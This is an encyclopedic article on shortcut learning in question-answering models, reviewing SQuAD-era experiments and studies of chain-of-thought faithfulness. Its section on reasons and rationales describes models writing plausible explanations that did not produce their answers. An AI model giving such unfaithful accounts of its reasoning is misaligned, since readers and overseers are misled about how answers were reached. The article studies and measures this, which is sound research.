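# Shortcut learning in question answering, and models that skip the intermediate steps of reasoning

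## What counts as a shortcut, and what it means to skip a step

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model learns a rule that produces right answers in a way its designers did not intend. In question answering it takes two main forms. A model can score well on a reading test while using very little of the text, and a model that explains its answers can write down reasoning that played no part in producing them. Researchers began documenting shortcut learning in question answering soon after 2016, when large datasets of questions about short passages became available. It remains a problem for the language models of 2026, many of which write out long reasoning before they answer.

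### A passage, a question and a score

Much of the early work concerns extractive question answering: the model receives a passage and a question, and answers by selecting a span, meaning an unbroken run of words from the passage. For one widely used dataset, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, paid crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and to highlight the answers, which gave 107,785 question-answer pairs. Here is an invented passage in the same style:

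> Henrik Dahl grew up in Osby. Marta Lind's painting of the harbour hangs in the Vessel Museum. Dahl founded the Vessel Museum in 1890.

The question is who founded the museum where Marta Lind's painting hangs. The passage has 24 words, so it has 300 possible spans, and the correct one is "Henrik Dahl".

The strictest way to score an answer is exact match, which gives credit only for a span identical to an accepted answer. The more common F1 score gives part credit for overlapping words. If $p$ is the share of the predicted words that appear in the accepted answer, and $r$ is the share of the accepted answer's words that appear in the prediction, then

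$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

A model that answers "Dahl" when the answer key has "Henrik Dahl" gets precision $p = 1$, recall $r = 1/2$ and an F1 of 67. Rajpurkar and colleagues ignore punctuation and articles, take the best score over all accepted answers to a question, and average over questions. People scored an F1 of 86.8 on SQuAD, and the first statistical model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built scored 51.0.

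Such a model assigns a probability to each candidate span. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers $\theta$ that fix its behaviour, so that the labelled answers become more probable. With $N$ examples, each made up of a passage $c_i$, a question $q_i$ and a labelled answer $a_i$, the quantity to minimise is the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid c_i, q_i).$$

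An example adds about 0.11 to the summed loss if the model gives the right span a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gives it 0.1. The formula includes the passage, the question and the answer, but not the steps used to reach the answer. Two rules that assign the same probabilities to the labelled answers therefore have exactly the same loss, however differently they compute those probabilities.

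### Rules that fit the data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of the problem by sorting decision rules into nested sets. Only some of the rules that map inputs to outputs fit the training data, and only some of those also work on new examples from the same source, which is what an ordinary test set contains. This smallest set includes both the intended rule and the shortcuts. Their performance differs only on data that differ systematically from the training set, called out-of-distribution data.

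Their demonstration uses a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use location. Shape would also have separated the training pictures, as would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a similar medical case, in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia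 was there.

On this account, failure on different data is part of what makes a rule a shortcut. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) instead defines shortcuts as correlations in the data that allow high performance without all the intended knowledge, and treats failure on altered data as a side effect. The second definition is more useful for question answering, because a rule can bypass the inference on a dataset even if nobody has yet built a test that would expose it. A shortcut is therefore a rule that gives right answers on the available data without the inference that the task's designers meant to require. This definition depends on somebody's intention, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution lies in the eye of the beholder.

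### Three failures on one question

The museum question is a multi-hop question, meaning its author intended it to require combining two or more facts in sequence. Here the facts are that the painting hangs in the Vessel Museum and that Dahl founded the museum. The Vessel Museum links these facts but is not named in the question. The literature calls such a link the bridge entity.

A model can get this question right without using the relevant sentences. The rule "for a question that starts with 'who', return the first person in the passage" finds Henrik Dahl in the sentence about Osby, and would still find him if the rest of the passage were about an unrelated subject. The rule is crude, but Sen and Saffari (2020) found in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* that similar rules based on a question's first word recovered over 40% of a trained model's F1 on four of five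 datasets.

A model can also use the right sentence but skip the bridging step, which here is establishing where the painting hangs. The word "founded" appears in the question and in one sentence of the passage, so the model can answer "Dahl" by returning the person named before that word.

The remaining failure is an explanation that misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Suppose one of these rules has produced "Henrik Dahl", and the model adds, "Lind's painting hangs in the Vessel Museum, and Dahl founded the Vessel Museum." Both statements are correct according to the passage, but the model did not use either fact in the way the explanation implies.

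The answer "Henrik Dahl" is the same in all these cases, and the same again for a model that made the intended inference. More questions of the same make would not help, because the pattern that lets the rule succeed is present in them too. Edited passages do better. An anti-shortcut example is a test item on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer and the intended inference a right one:

| Passage | First person in the passage | First person before "founded" | Intended inference |
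|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Dahl | Dahl | Dahl |
| Lind's sentence comes first | Lind | Dahl | Dahl |
| The painting hangs in the Northgate Museum, and a final sentence reads "Olga Berg founded the Northgate Museum" | Dahl | Dahl | Berg |

Even so, a rule that returns the *last* person before "founded" passes all three rows. Tests on answers can eliminate particular rules without proving that the model made the inference. Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score. They adapt this from Lloyd Morgan's canon, a principle in animal psychology against crediting an animal with a higher mental process when a lower one would explain its behaviour. This presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model has the ability. It does not show that the ability is missing, and Geirhos and colleagues do not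 claim that it does.

### Reasons, and whether they did any work

A rationale is a text, or a selection of the input, offered as the reason for an answer. The sentence about Lind's painting and Dahl's museum is an example. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) distinguishes extractive rationales, which pick out words of the input, from free-text rationales, which can supply a step that the input leaves unstated. For the museum question, an extractive rationale would highlight the last two sentences of the passage. A model that learns to produce both the answer and a free-text rationale is called self-rationalising.

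Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, distinguish models that predict and then explain from models that explain and then predict. The order matters because only text written before the answer could have influenced it. Reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer is called chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained such text by placing a few worked examples in the prompt, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as standard since then. For the museum question, the chain might read: "The painting hangs in the Vessel Museum. Dahl founded the Vessel Museum. So the answer is Henrik Dahl."

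A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek-R1 is one example. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its output, and an outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer passes a check. A reasoning model that answers "Henrik Dahl" gets the same reward whether its chain of thought went through the Vessel Museum or stopped at the first name. As with the loss formula, the training signal doesn't depend on the intermediate steps, even though the model now writes a long text before answering.

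An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true of the model, and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. The two are easy to confuse, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that they should be evaluated separately. For a model that returns the first name it finds, the museum rationale is plausible but unfaithful. "Henrik Dahl is the first person in the passage" would be a faithful explanation, but readers would not accept it as a reason for the answer.

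They therefore argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading the explanation. A person who already understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation, so a reader's approval shows only that the explanation is plausible. As an example of the harm, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that is not the model's actual basis for it. They would also ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful, because every explanation is an approximation and a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

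Although plausibility and faithfulness are different properties, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them across models. The language model GPT-4o scored plausibility, and faithfulness was measured through interventions inside the models being studied. The sample was small, and a correlation across models does not justify trusting a particular explanation just because it reads well.

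Causal dependence is narrower than faithfulness and easier to test. The answer depends causally on the reasoning text if changing only that text changes the answer. To test this on the chain of thought above, we can change its second sentence to "Lind founded the Vessel Museum", remove the conclusion, leave the passage and question alone, and ask the model for the answer. If it now returns "Marta Lind", the answer depended on the written step. If it still returns "Henrik Dahl", that step did not determine the answer, at least on this item.

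Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning written before an answer does not necessarily cause it. They also distinguish whether the reasoning is faithful from whether the answer depends on it. A model may settle its answer early and then correctly describe how it got there, so the reasoning is faithful but did not affect the answer. The text may also change the answer through a signal in its phrasing that a human reader would miss, even though the text does not explain the answer faithfully.

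### How researchers look past the answer

The answer alone does not show whether a model took a shortcut or skipped a step, so researchers intervene and observe the effects. They remove or alter the input, alter the reasoning text, or inspect and alter the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute between input and output.

Input tests don't require access to the model's internals. If a model still answers "Henrik Dahl" after the sentence that places the painting in the Vessel Museum is deleted, it did not need that link. In a stronger version, researchers train a model on questions without passages, or passages without questions, and measure how well it does. High scores prove that the dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a model given the full input relies on it. Input tests can also check whether a model's explanations are faithful. In one test that Siegel and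 colleagues describe, the experimenter inserts a word into the input, and if the prediction changes but the explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. A model could pass by repeating its entire input as the explanation, so Siegel and colleagues prefer to measure whether explanations mention influential words more often than words with little influence.

Lanham and colleagues made changes like the museum edit to many chains of thought. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots, and recorded whether the answers changed.

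Latent reasoning consists of intermediate steps that a model carries out in its activations without writing them down. A researcher with access to the activations can look for such a step. For the museum question, that would mean finding an internal trace of the Vessel Museum, replacing it with the trace of a different museum, and checking whether the answer changes to match. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind, using a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the activity representing Texas and activated that for California, the model's output changed from Austin to Sacramento.

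These methods measure different things and do not always agree. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applied other tests to chains of thought that one common test had marked as unfaithful, and for some models more than half passed. A claim that a model's reasoning is unfaithful therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

### When skipping a step is harmless

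A missing written step is not in itself a fault. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model took the middle step internally and also used a direct association, so it both reasoned and used a shortcut. On an easy set of grade-school science questions, Lanham and colleagues' model scored 96% with or without a chain of thought. Making its answers depend on the written reasoning would have gained almost nothing in accuracy, though a reader who took that reasoning for the cause of the answers would still have been misled.

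A model may also answer from memory. If Dahl and his museum were real and famous, a language model could name him without consulting the passage. That would satisfy a visitor who wanted the founder's name, but not an examiner testing reading, because the model would still answer "Henrik Dahl" if someone edited the passage to make Olga Berg the founder.

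## Reading-comprehension models that answered without reading, 2016 to 2020

By 2020 the best models scored higher than people on both the original SQuAD dataset, by then called SQuAD 1.1, and SQuAD 2.0, which adds about 50,000 questions that look answerable but have no answer in the passage. Sen and Saffari took this result as their starting point. Models had closed the gap quickly. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) reported that in mid-2017 the best system had an F1 of 84.7, against 91.2 for people. The human score that Rajpurkar and colleagues first published was lower, at 86.8.

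A model that scores above the human baseline matches the answer key more closely than the people who took the same test, but it doesn't necessarily read better than they do. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups changed the questions, passages or training data to find out how models achieved these scores.

### Matching words

Researchers can test how much reading a dataset requires by building a system that does very little. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, started from the rule that the answer should be of the type the question asks for and should be close to words from the question. One of their examples asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage first mentions building work on many palaces and churches, then lists the best examples with their dates, including "St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)".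 A reader has to combine the sentences to know that the dates refer to building, but a system following the rule only has to find a date next to the church's name.

Their first system follows the rule closely and largely ignores word order. It scores the span from word $s$ to word $e$ as

$$g(s,e) = g_{\text{type}}(s,e) + g_{\text{ctxt}}(s,e).$$

The type score compares the span and the words nearest to it with the question word, or with the noun phrase after "what" or "which". The context score measures how many question words appear within 5, 10 and 20 words of the span. This system reached an F1 of 56.2 on SQuAD's public development set, which researchers use for testing because the official test set is secret.

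Their second system, FastQA, processes words in order with a recurrent neural network, but lacks the layer that rival systems used to compare every question word with every passage word. Instead, it gives each passage word two marks that show whether that word, or a similar one, occurs in the question. FastQA scored 77.1 on the official test set, against 77.9 for the best earlier single model. The marks account for most of its success. Without them, the network scored 58.2 on the development set, and adding just a yes-or-no mark raised that to 71.8.

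Weissenborn and colleagues then checked FastQA's answers by hand. The rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers and explained 35 of 55 mistakes. The mistakes are better evidence that FastQA used the rule, because a correct answer will usually have the right type and appear near question words however the model found it. For example, when asked which religion the Yuan discouraged in order to support Buddhism, FastQA answered "Tibetan", from a phrase about Tibetan Buddhism, instead of Taoism. Weissenborn and colleagues believed that other models had mostly learned the same rule, but they inferred this from similar scores, which different rules can also produce.

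Jia and Liang tested the other models directly. If a model matches words, a sentence with the right words and the wrong content should fool it. Their program makes such a sentence in four steps:

1. It alters the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list.
3. It turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules.
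4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other crowdworkers throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the true answer.

One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage gives the answer as John Elway. After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, a leading model answered "Jeff Dean".

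The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but this version of the test tries up to five added sentences and keeps the worst result, so it also counts ordinary slips. With a single randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2 and the sixteen models averaged 46.6. Jia and Liang looked more closely at four of the models. When an added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had picked a span from that sentence in 96.6% of cases, compared with 27.3% for people.

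The questions that models still answered correctly after the sentence was added also suggest word matching. The study tested BiDAF, a widely used model of the time, both singly and as an ensemble, a group of copies that answer jointly. Of the questions the ensemble still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Models were also more likely to keep answering short questions correctly. Changing one word of a short question produces an added sentence that has little in common with the question, whereas one made from a long question still shares most of its words.

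Training on such sentences helped less than it first seemed to. BiDAF's F1 on the altered passages rose from 34.8 to 70.4 after Jia and Liang added similar sentences to its training data. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the earlier fake answers, such as "Jeff Dean".

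Word matching worked so well on SQuAD because the answer was usually in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, counted these shared words, leaving out common function words, and found that this was true of 76.3% of questions. BiDAF had an F1 of 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the others. On Jia and Liang's altered passages, when the answer was in the best-matching sentence, BiDAF's F1 rose from 58.2 to 81.1 after all the other sentences were removed.

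### Taking away the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, complained that researchers often published datasets without reporting how well a model does when it ignores the question or the passage. They measured this for five datasets by training existing models on corrupted data. They paired each passage with a random question to test models on the passage alone. To test models on the question alone, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them.

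On some datasets, models could answer many questions with part of the input missing. bAbI is a collection of artificial stories and questions made from templates. On 14 of its 20 tasks, a model given only the passage was right more than half the time. On another bAbI task, a model given only the question reached 91%, compared with 93% for a model given both. The Children's Book Test asks for a word missing from the sentence that follows a 20-sentence extract. When the missing word was a verb, one model scored 55.7% without the extract and 52.5% with it.

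In Who-did-What, a dataset of news articles, models fill in a person's missing name from an average of 3.5 candidates. A model that wasn't shown the question scored 52.2%, compared with 67.0% for the full model. The dataset's creators had tried to prevent this in 2016 by removing questions that a solver could get right by always choosing the first name in the passage or the most frequent one.

SQuAD held up well in Kaushik and Lipton's tests. The full model had an F1 of 79.1, compared with 14.8 for the passage-only model and 4.0 for the question-only model, and they called the dataset unusually carefully designed. These results are compatible with the evidence of word matching, because matching words requires both the question and the passage. The tests detect rules that use only one of the two, and such rules rarely worked on SQuAD.

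Sugawara and colleagues trained BiDAF on whole questions and tested it on questions cut to their first four, two or one tokens (roughly, words). Its F1 score on SQuAD fell from 77.2 on whole questions to 44.6, 25.0 and 14.9 respectively. It correctly answered "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" from the first word alone. The passage contains only one date, November 2014, so a person who saw only "When" would give the same answer. This item therefore cannot distinguish a model that reads well from one that only looks for a date.

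On other datasets, models scored about as well with only the first token of the question as with all of it. QAngaroo's makers built its questions by chaining facts together, yet BiDAF scored 49.3 with the full question and 47.5 with only the first token. The questions are database entries with a blank, such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England", so the first token already shows what kind of answer is needed. On MCTest, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories, a different model got 34.3% with the full question and 34.9% with only the first word, while guessing gives 25%. That model did too poorly on MCTest for the comparison to show much about the dataset, and Sugawara and colleagues took the result as a sign that the questions are hard.

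They also collected the questions that neither word matching nor the opening words seemed to solve. These made up only 15.7% of SQuAD, and BiDAF's F1 on them was 45.2. Part of the low score comes from the selection method, because they chose these questions partly by finding ones BiDAF got wrong when it saw only the first two tokens of each question.

### Where the answer sits

A rule can also depend on an answer's place in the passage. About a third of SQuAD's training questions (28,263 of 87,599) have their answer in the passage's first sentence. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on these questions alone. BERT is a language model already trained on a large amount of general text, so researchers can adapt it to a task with comparatively little further training.

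The resulting model had an F1 of 37.48 on the development set, compared with 85.06 for BERT trained on an equally large random sample. It scored 85.81 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 when it was anywhere else. Ko and colleagues recovered most of the performance by shuffling the sentences of the training passages, which raised the overall score to 81.90. They got nearly the same result, 81.64, by pairing BERT during training with a second model that used only the typical positions of answers, then removing that model before testing. Because the second model already supplied the position, BERT had to learn other cues.

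BERT trained on the whole of SQuAD showed no preference for answers in the first sentence, scoring 88.68 on those and 88.61 on the rest. So BERT will learn a rule about position if the rule always works on its training data, but it did not learn this one from SQuAD as published.

### BERT on five datasets

Much of the earlier work tested models that BERT later outperformed. Sen and Saffari ran a wider set of tests on BERT, training a separate copy on each of five datasets: SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA (questions by trivia enthusiasts, later paired with Wikipedia articles), Natural Questions (Google searches), QuAC (questions one crowdworker asked another about an article) and NewsQA (questions about CNN stories, written from the headline and a summary). The versions they used all included unanswerable questions.

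Little of what a model learned on one dataset carried over to another. The SQuAD model dropped from 75.6 on SQuAD to 48.7 on Natural Questions, although both datasets use Wikipedia, and the TriviaQA model scored 10.5 on NewsQA. Word matching did seem to carry over. More of the five models got an answerable question right when it shared more words with its passage, but fewer recognised that an unanswerable question had no answer when it shared more words. The second pattern is hard to explain as good reading.

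Sen and Saffari next corrupted the training data by replacing the correct answer in 10%, 50% or 90% of the answerable examples with a random string from the same passage. They scored the models on answerable questions only. With 90% random answers, F1 fell from 46.8 to 0.0 on TriviaQA, from 56.3 to 2.0 on NewsQA, from 78.5 to 32.1 on SQuAD, and from 70.6 to 19.4 on Natural Questions. Sen and Saffari concluded that some questions in SQuAD and Natural Questions are trivial to answer. Another possible explanation is that BERT learned from the 10% of answers left correct. About two thirds of SQuAD 2.0's questions are answerable, so the corrupted training set still contained more than 8,000 correct answers, and the random ones did not point consistently to any other rule. This makes the experiment weaker evidence of a shortcut than the tests that change what a trained model sees.

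In those tests, Sen and Saffari left the training data alone. They shuffled the sentences of the passage, cut the question to its first half, its first word or nothing, inserted "really", "definitely" or "actually" before the main verb, or negated the question. The F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Unchanged | Sentences shuffled | First half of question | First word | No question | Filler word | Negated |
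|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 69.5 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 38.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 42.0 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 67.6 | 68.9 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 32.4 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 31.2 | 16.1 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 48.2 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 |

On SQuAD and QuAC, shuffling the order of the sentences lowered scores by less than 7% of the original, so most of those questions did not require the model to follow a passage from one sentence to the next. Scores fell more on TriviaQA and NewsQA, which have much longer passages, averaging over 700 words.

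The Natural Questions model kept 68% of its score when given only the first word of each question. It probably helped that Sen and Saffari gave the model just the paragraph that an annotator had chosen as the long answer, since a paragraph of about 96 words has few possible answers to a "who" or "when" question. They also noted that BERT lost 46% of its TriviaQA score under the same restriction, whereas BiDAF had lost 75% in Sugawara and colleagues' test, and suggested that BERT might have overfitted more. But the percentages are not directly comparable, because the two groups used different selections of TriviaQA and Sen and Saffari's included unanswerable questions.

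Adding a filler word to a question barely changes its meaning, but it lowered scores by between 2 and about 6 points. On SQuAD, the drop was larger than the 4.6 points lost on answerable questions when half of the training examples had random answers.

### The first name in the passage

Priyanka Sen writes in *How to make AI better at reading comprehension*, a popular account from Amazon Web Services, that one model took a shortcut by answering every "who" question with the first proper name it found in the passage. She adds that such simple rules reach almost 40% of the scores of current models.

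Sen and Saffari's paper does not report a trained model that behaves this way. It reports two hand-made rules, which they ran with spaCy, a software library that can label the people, places and dates in a text. One rule goes by the first word of the question. For "who" it returns the first person in the passage, for "when" the first date, for "where" the first location, and for "what" the first organisation, event or work of art. The other rule returns the first person in the passage whatever the question is, even if it begins with "when". The percentages below give each rule's F1 as a share of BERT's:

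| Dataset | BERT | Rule based on the question's first word | Rule that always returns the first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 30.0 (40%) | 26.7 (35%) |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 25.2 (43%) | 8.9 (15%) |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 35.9 (49%) | 24.1 (33%) |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 17.2 (52%) | 6.0 (18%) |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 11.3 (19%) | 8.8 (15%) |

The first-word rule's exact share on SQuAD is 39.7%, which is probably the source of the article's "almost 40%". The person rule scores about a third as high as BERT on SQuAD and Natural Questions, and much lower relative to BERT on the other three datasets.

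A rule that answers "when" with a person's name does surprisingly well on SQuAD, perhaps partly because some questions are unanswerable. If a passage mentions no person, the rule returns nothing, and an empty answer to an unanswerable question earns full marks. Sen and Saffari do not separate these cases from the ones where the rule found the right name.

The rules' scores are evidence about the datasets, not about BERT. To show that BERT used the first-name rule, someone would have to compare its answers with the rule's on each question, especially "who" questions where the first person named is the wrong answer. Sen and Saffari report no such comparison. Two years later, *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* still listed a lack of public challenge sets, which could include such questions, as one of its two main concerns.

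The shuffling test is the closest thing to direct evidence about BERT, and it counts against the story. Shuffling often changes which name comes first, as moving Lind's sentence did in the museum passage. A model that depended on the first name should therefore lose heavily, but BERT lost only 5.1 points on SQuAD. Sen and Saffari concluded from the shuffling results that models "do not rely on naive approaches, like position", and Ko and colleagues' scores for BERT trained on all of SQuAD are consistent with that. The test doesn't rule out the habit for "who" questions, because these are only part of each dataset and Sen and Saffari did not score them separately. The story most likely arose because the article calls the first-word rule a "model", and that rule does answer every "who" question with the first person in the passage.

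### When the right answer is no answer

The strangest result in the table of BERT's scores is on SQuAD 2.0, where the model scored 22.8 with the first word of the question and 49.5 with no question at all. The cause is the scoring of unanswerable questions, which gives a model full marks for declining to answer. A model that declined every time would have an F1 equal to the percentage of unanswerable questions in the test.

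Sen and Saffari say the score rose from 22.8 to 49.5 mostly because the model did better on the unanswerable questions. It evidently declined to answer more often when the question was empty than when it was a bare "who" or "what". Declining is the sensible response to an empty question, so the 49.5 is poor evidence that the model had learned to answer without reading. In Kaushik and Lipton's test on the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer, the passage-only model scored 14.8.

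The negation test can mislead in a similar way. Sen and Saffari changed questions like "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader" but kept the original answer in the key, so a low score is good. BERT trained on Natural Questions had an F1 of 68.9, 94% of its normal score, so it mostly ignored the negation. BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 had an F1 of 2.0. Taken alone, that result would suggest that SQuAD 2.0 had taught BERT what "not" means.

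Models could have learned a simpler rule from the training data, which is to decline any question containing "n't" or "never". In SQuAD 2.0, 85% of the training questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" are unanswerable. In the other four datasets, the figures range from 6% to 48%. Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions on purpose, and they may have found negation a convenient way to do it. A pattern that comes from how people wrote the examples is called an annotation artefact. A model that followed this rule would be right on most of those training questions and would also do very well on Sen and Saffari's negated ones. It would fail on a negated question that the passage does answer, such as which of two kings never invaded England.

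## Why training settles on shortcuts, and what changing the data did

In SQuAD 2.0's training set, the rule of declining every question that contains "n't" fails on only 15% of such questions, and only those failures push the model away from the rule. More generally, when a shortcut and the intended inference pick the same answer, both can reach the same loss, so a model that has the shortcut gains almost nothing from also learning the inference. Learning the inference lowers the loss mainly on anti-shortcut examples, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

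### The loss that a shortcut leaves

Suppose a training set has 100 items with two candidate answers each. The shortcut picks the right answer on 90 items and the wrong one on 10, while the intended inference is right on all 100. A model that guesses gives each candidate a probability of 0.5, so its summed loss is $100 \times 0.693 = 69.3$.

Now suppose the model learns the shortcut and nothing else. It can't tell the 90 items from the 10, so it gives the shortcut's answer the same probability $p$ on all of them. Its summed loss is

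$$-90\log p - 10\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.9$, where it equals 32.5. Each of the 90 items then adds 0.105, or 9.5 in total, and each of the 10 adds 2.303, or 23.0 in total. A tenth of the items carry 71% of the remaining loss.

Gradient descent lowers the loss through many small changes to the parameters. Each item pulls on the candidates' scores in proportion to one minus the probability of the right answer. At $p = 0.9$, the 90 items each pull towards more reliance on the shortcut with strength 0.1, and the 10 each pull towards less with strength 0.9. Both sides add up to 9, so the reliance stays where it is. The loss can fall further only if the model learns something that separates the 10 items from the 90. The intended inference would do that, but so would memorising the 10 items or finding a second shortcut that fits them.

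With one anti-shortcut item in 100, the shortcut alone reduces the loss to 5.6. With no such items, the shortcut can bring the loss as close to zero as training allows, so making the inference can't reduce it further.

This arithmetic explains why a model might keep using a shortcut, but not why it would learn the shortcut first. The inference lowers the loss more than the shortcut does from the start of training, so the order in which the model learns them must depend on how easily gradient descent finds each rule.

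### Shortcuts against paraphrases

To compare questions that a shortcut can answer with questions that it can't, researchers need a dataset that labels which are which. No reading dataset had such labels, so Lai, Zhang and colleagues built two from SQuAD for *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021). Every entry has a shortcut version and a challenging version that requires the model to recognise a paraphrase. They made the paraphrases by machine-translating sentences from English into German, then Chinese, then back into English.

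In one dataset, the shortcut is to look for the right type of answer. For example, a question asks who was named "the most influential music girl", and the passage says that Forbes rated Beyoncé the most powerful female musician. The challenging version also mentions a singer called Lisa, so the model has to match the question's description to the passage's. The shortcut version leaves Lisa out, so the word "who" is enough to identify the answer. In the other dataset, the shortcut is word matching. Its shortcut passages contain both a sentence that repeats the question's words and a paraphrase of that sentence, while the challenging passages contain only the paraphrase.

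The labels are mostly right. Lai and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand and found that 36 of the 40 shortcut versions could be solved with the shortcut. Of the 36 challenging versions that had an answer, 30 required understanding the paraphrase.

They then trained BiDAF (2017) and BERT (2019) on mixtures containing 0% to 90% shortcut questions. On the answer-type dataset, BiDAF's F1 on challenging questions fell from 69 when the training data had no shortcut questions to 55 when it had 90%, while its score on shortcut questions changed little. One challenging passage says that Martin Luther entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. BiDAF gave the right year for his graduation when trained only on challenging questions, but it relied only on finding a date when shortcut questions made up more than 70% of the training data.

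Lai and colleagues conclude that a high share of shortcut questions hinders a model from learning to handle paraphrase. Part of the drop could come simply from having fewer challenging questions to train on. The answer-type training set has 6,306 entries, so a mixture with 90% shortcut questions contains only about 630 challenging ones. A model would probably learn less about paraphrase from 630 examples than from 6,306, whatever else the set contained. Training on those 630 alone would separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

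There is more direct evidence that shortcuts are easier to learn. BERT took 250 steps to reach an F1 of 90 on its own training set when trained only on answer-type shortcut questions, and 350 steps when trained only on the challenging versions. Lai and colleagues also hid part of BERT's last layer from the component that selects the answer. For shortcut questions, 96 of the layer's 768 units were enough to reach an F1 of 91, while the challenging questions took 384.

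In mixed training, scores on shortcut questions rose first. When 10% of the questions were shortcut questions, the gap between BiDAF's scores on shortcut and challenging questions peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24. When 90% were shortcut questions, its score on challenging questions stayed roughly flat for the next 800 steps. Lai and colleagues guess that the few unsolved questions "could not motivate the model" to look for a better solution. But in the example with 100 items, the few unsolved items account for most of the remaining loss, so too little loss is probably not the obstacle. The model may have had too few examples to learn paraphrase from, or may have fitted them in some other way.

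### Which shortcut comes first

A dataset usually allows several shortcuts at once. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared three:

- **Position:** the answer is in the passage's first sentence.
- **Word matching:** the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- **Answer type:** the passage contains only one name, date or other entity of the type the question asks for.

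They trained BERT and RoBERTa (2019), which has BERT's design but different initial training, on questions that could be answered using any one of three rules: position, word matching or answer type. They then tested the models on questions where only one rule worked and on questions where none did. On both SQuAD 1.1 and Natural Questions, the models scored highest where only position worked, and that score climbed steeply within the first several hundred training steps. They also scored higher where only word matching or only answer type worked than where no rule did, so they had learned a mixture of the rules.

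The shortcut a model prefers can change during training. On two multiple-choice datasets, models at first favoured the option that shared the most words with the passage and question. Later they relied more on single words that tended to appear in right or wrong options, such as "and" in one of the datasets. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that language models may be able to compare two texts from the outset, but need hundreds of training steps to learn a quirk of one dataset. How easily a model learns a shortcut therefore depends partly on what it learned before.

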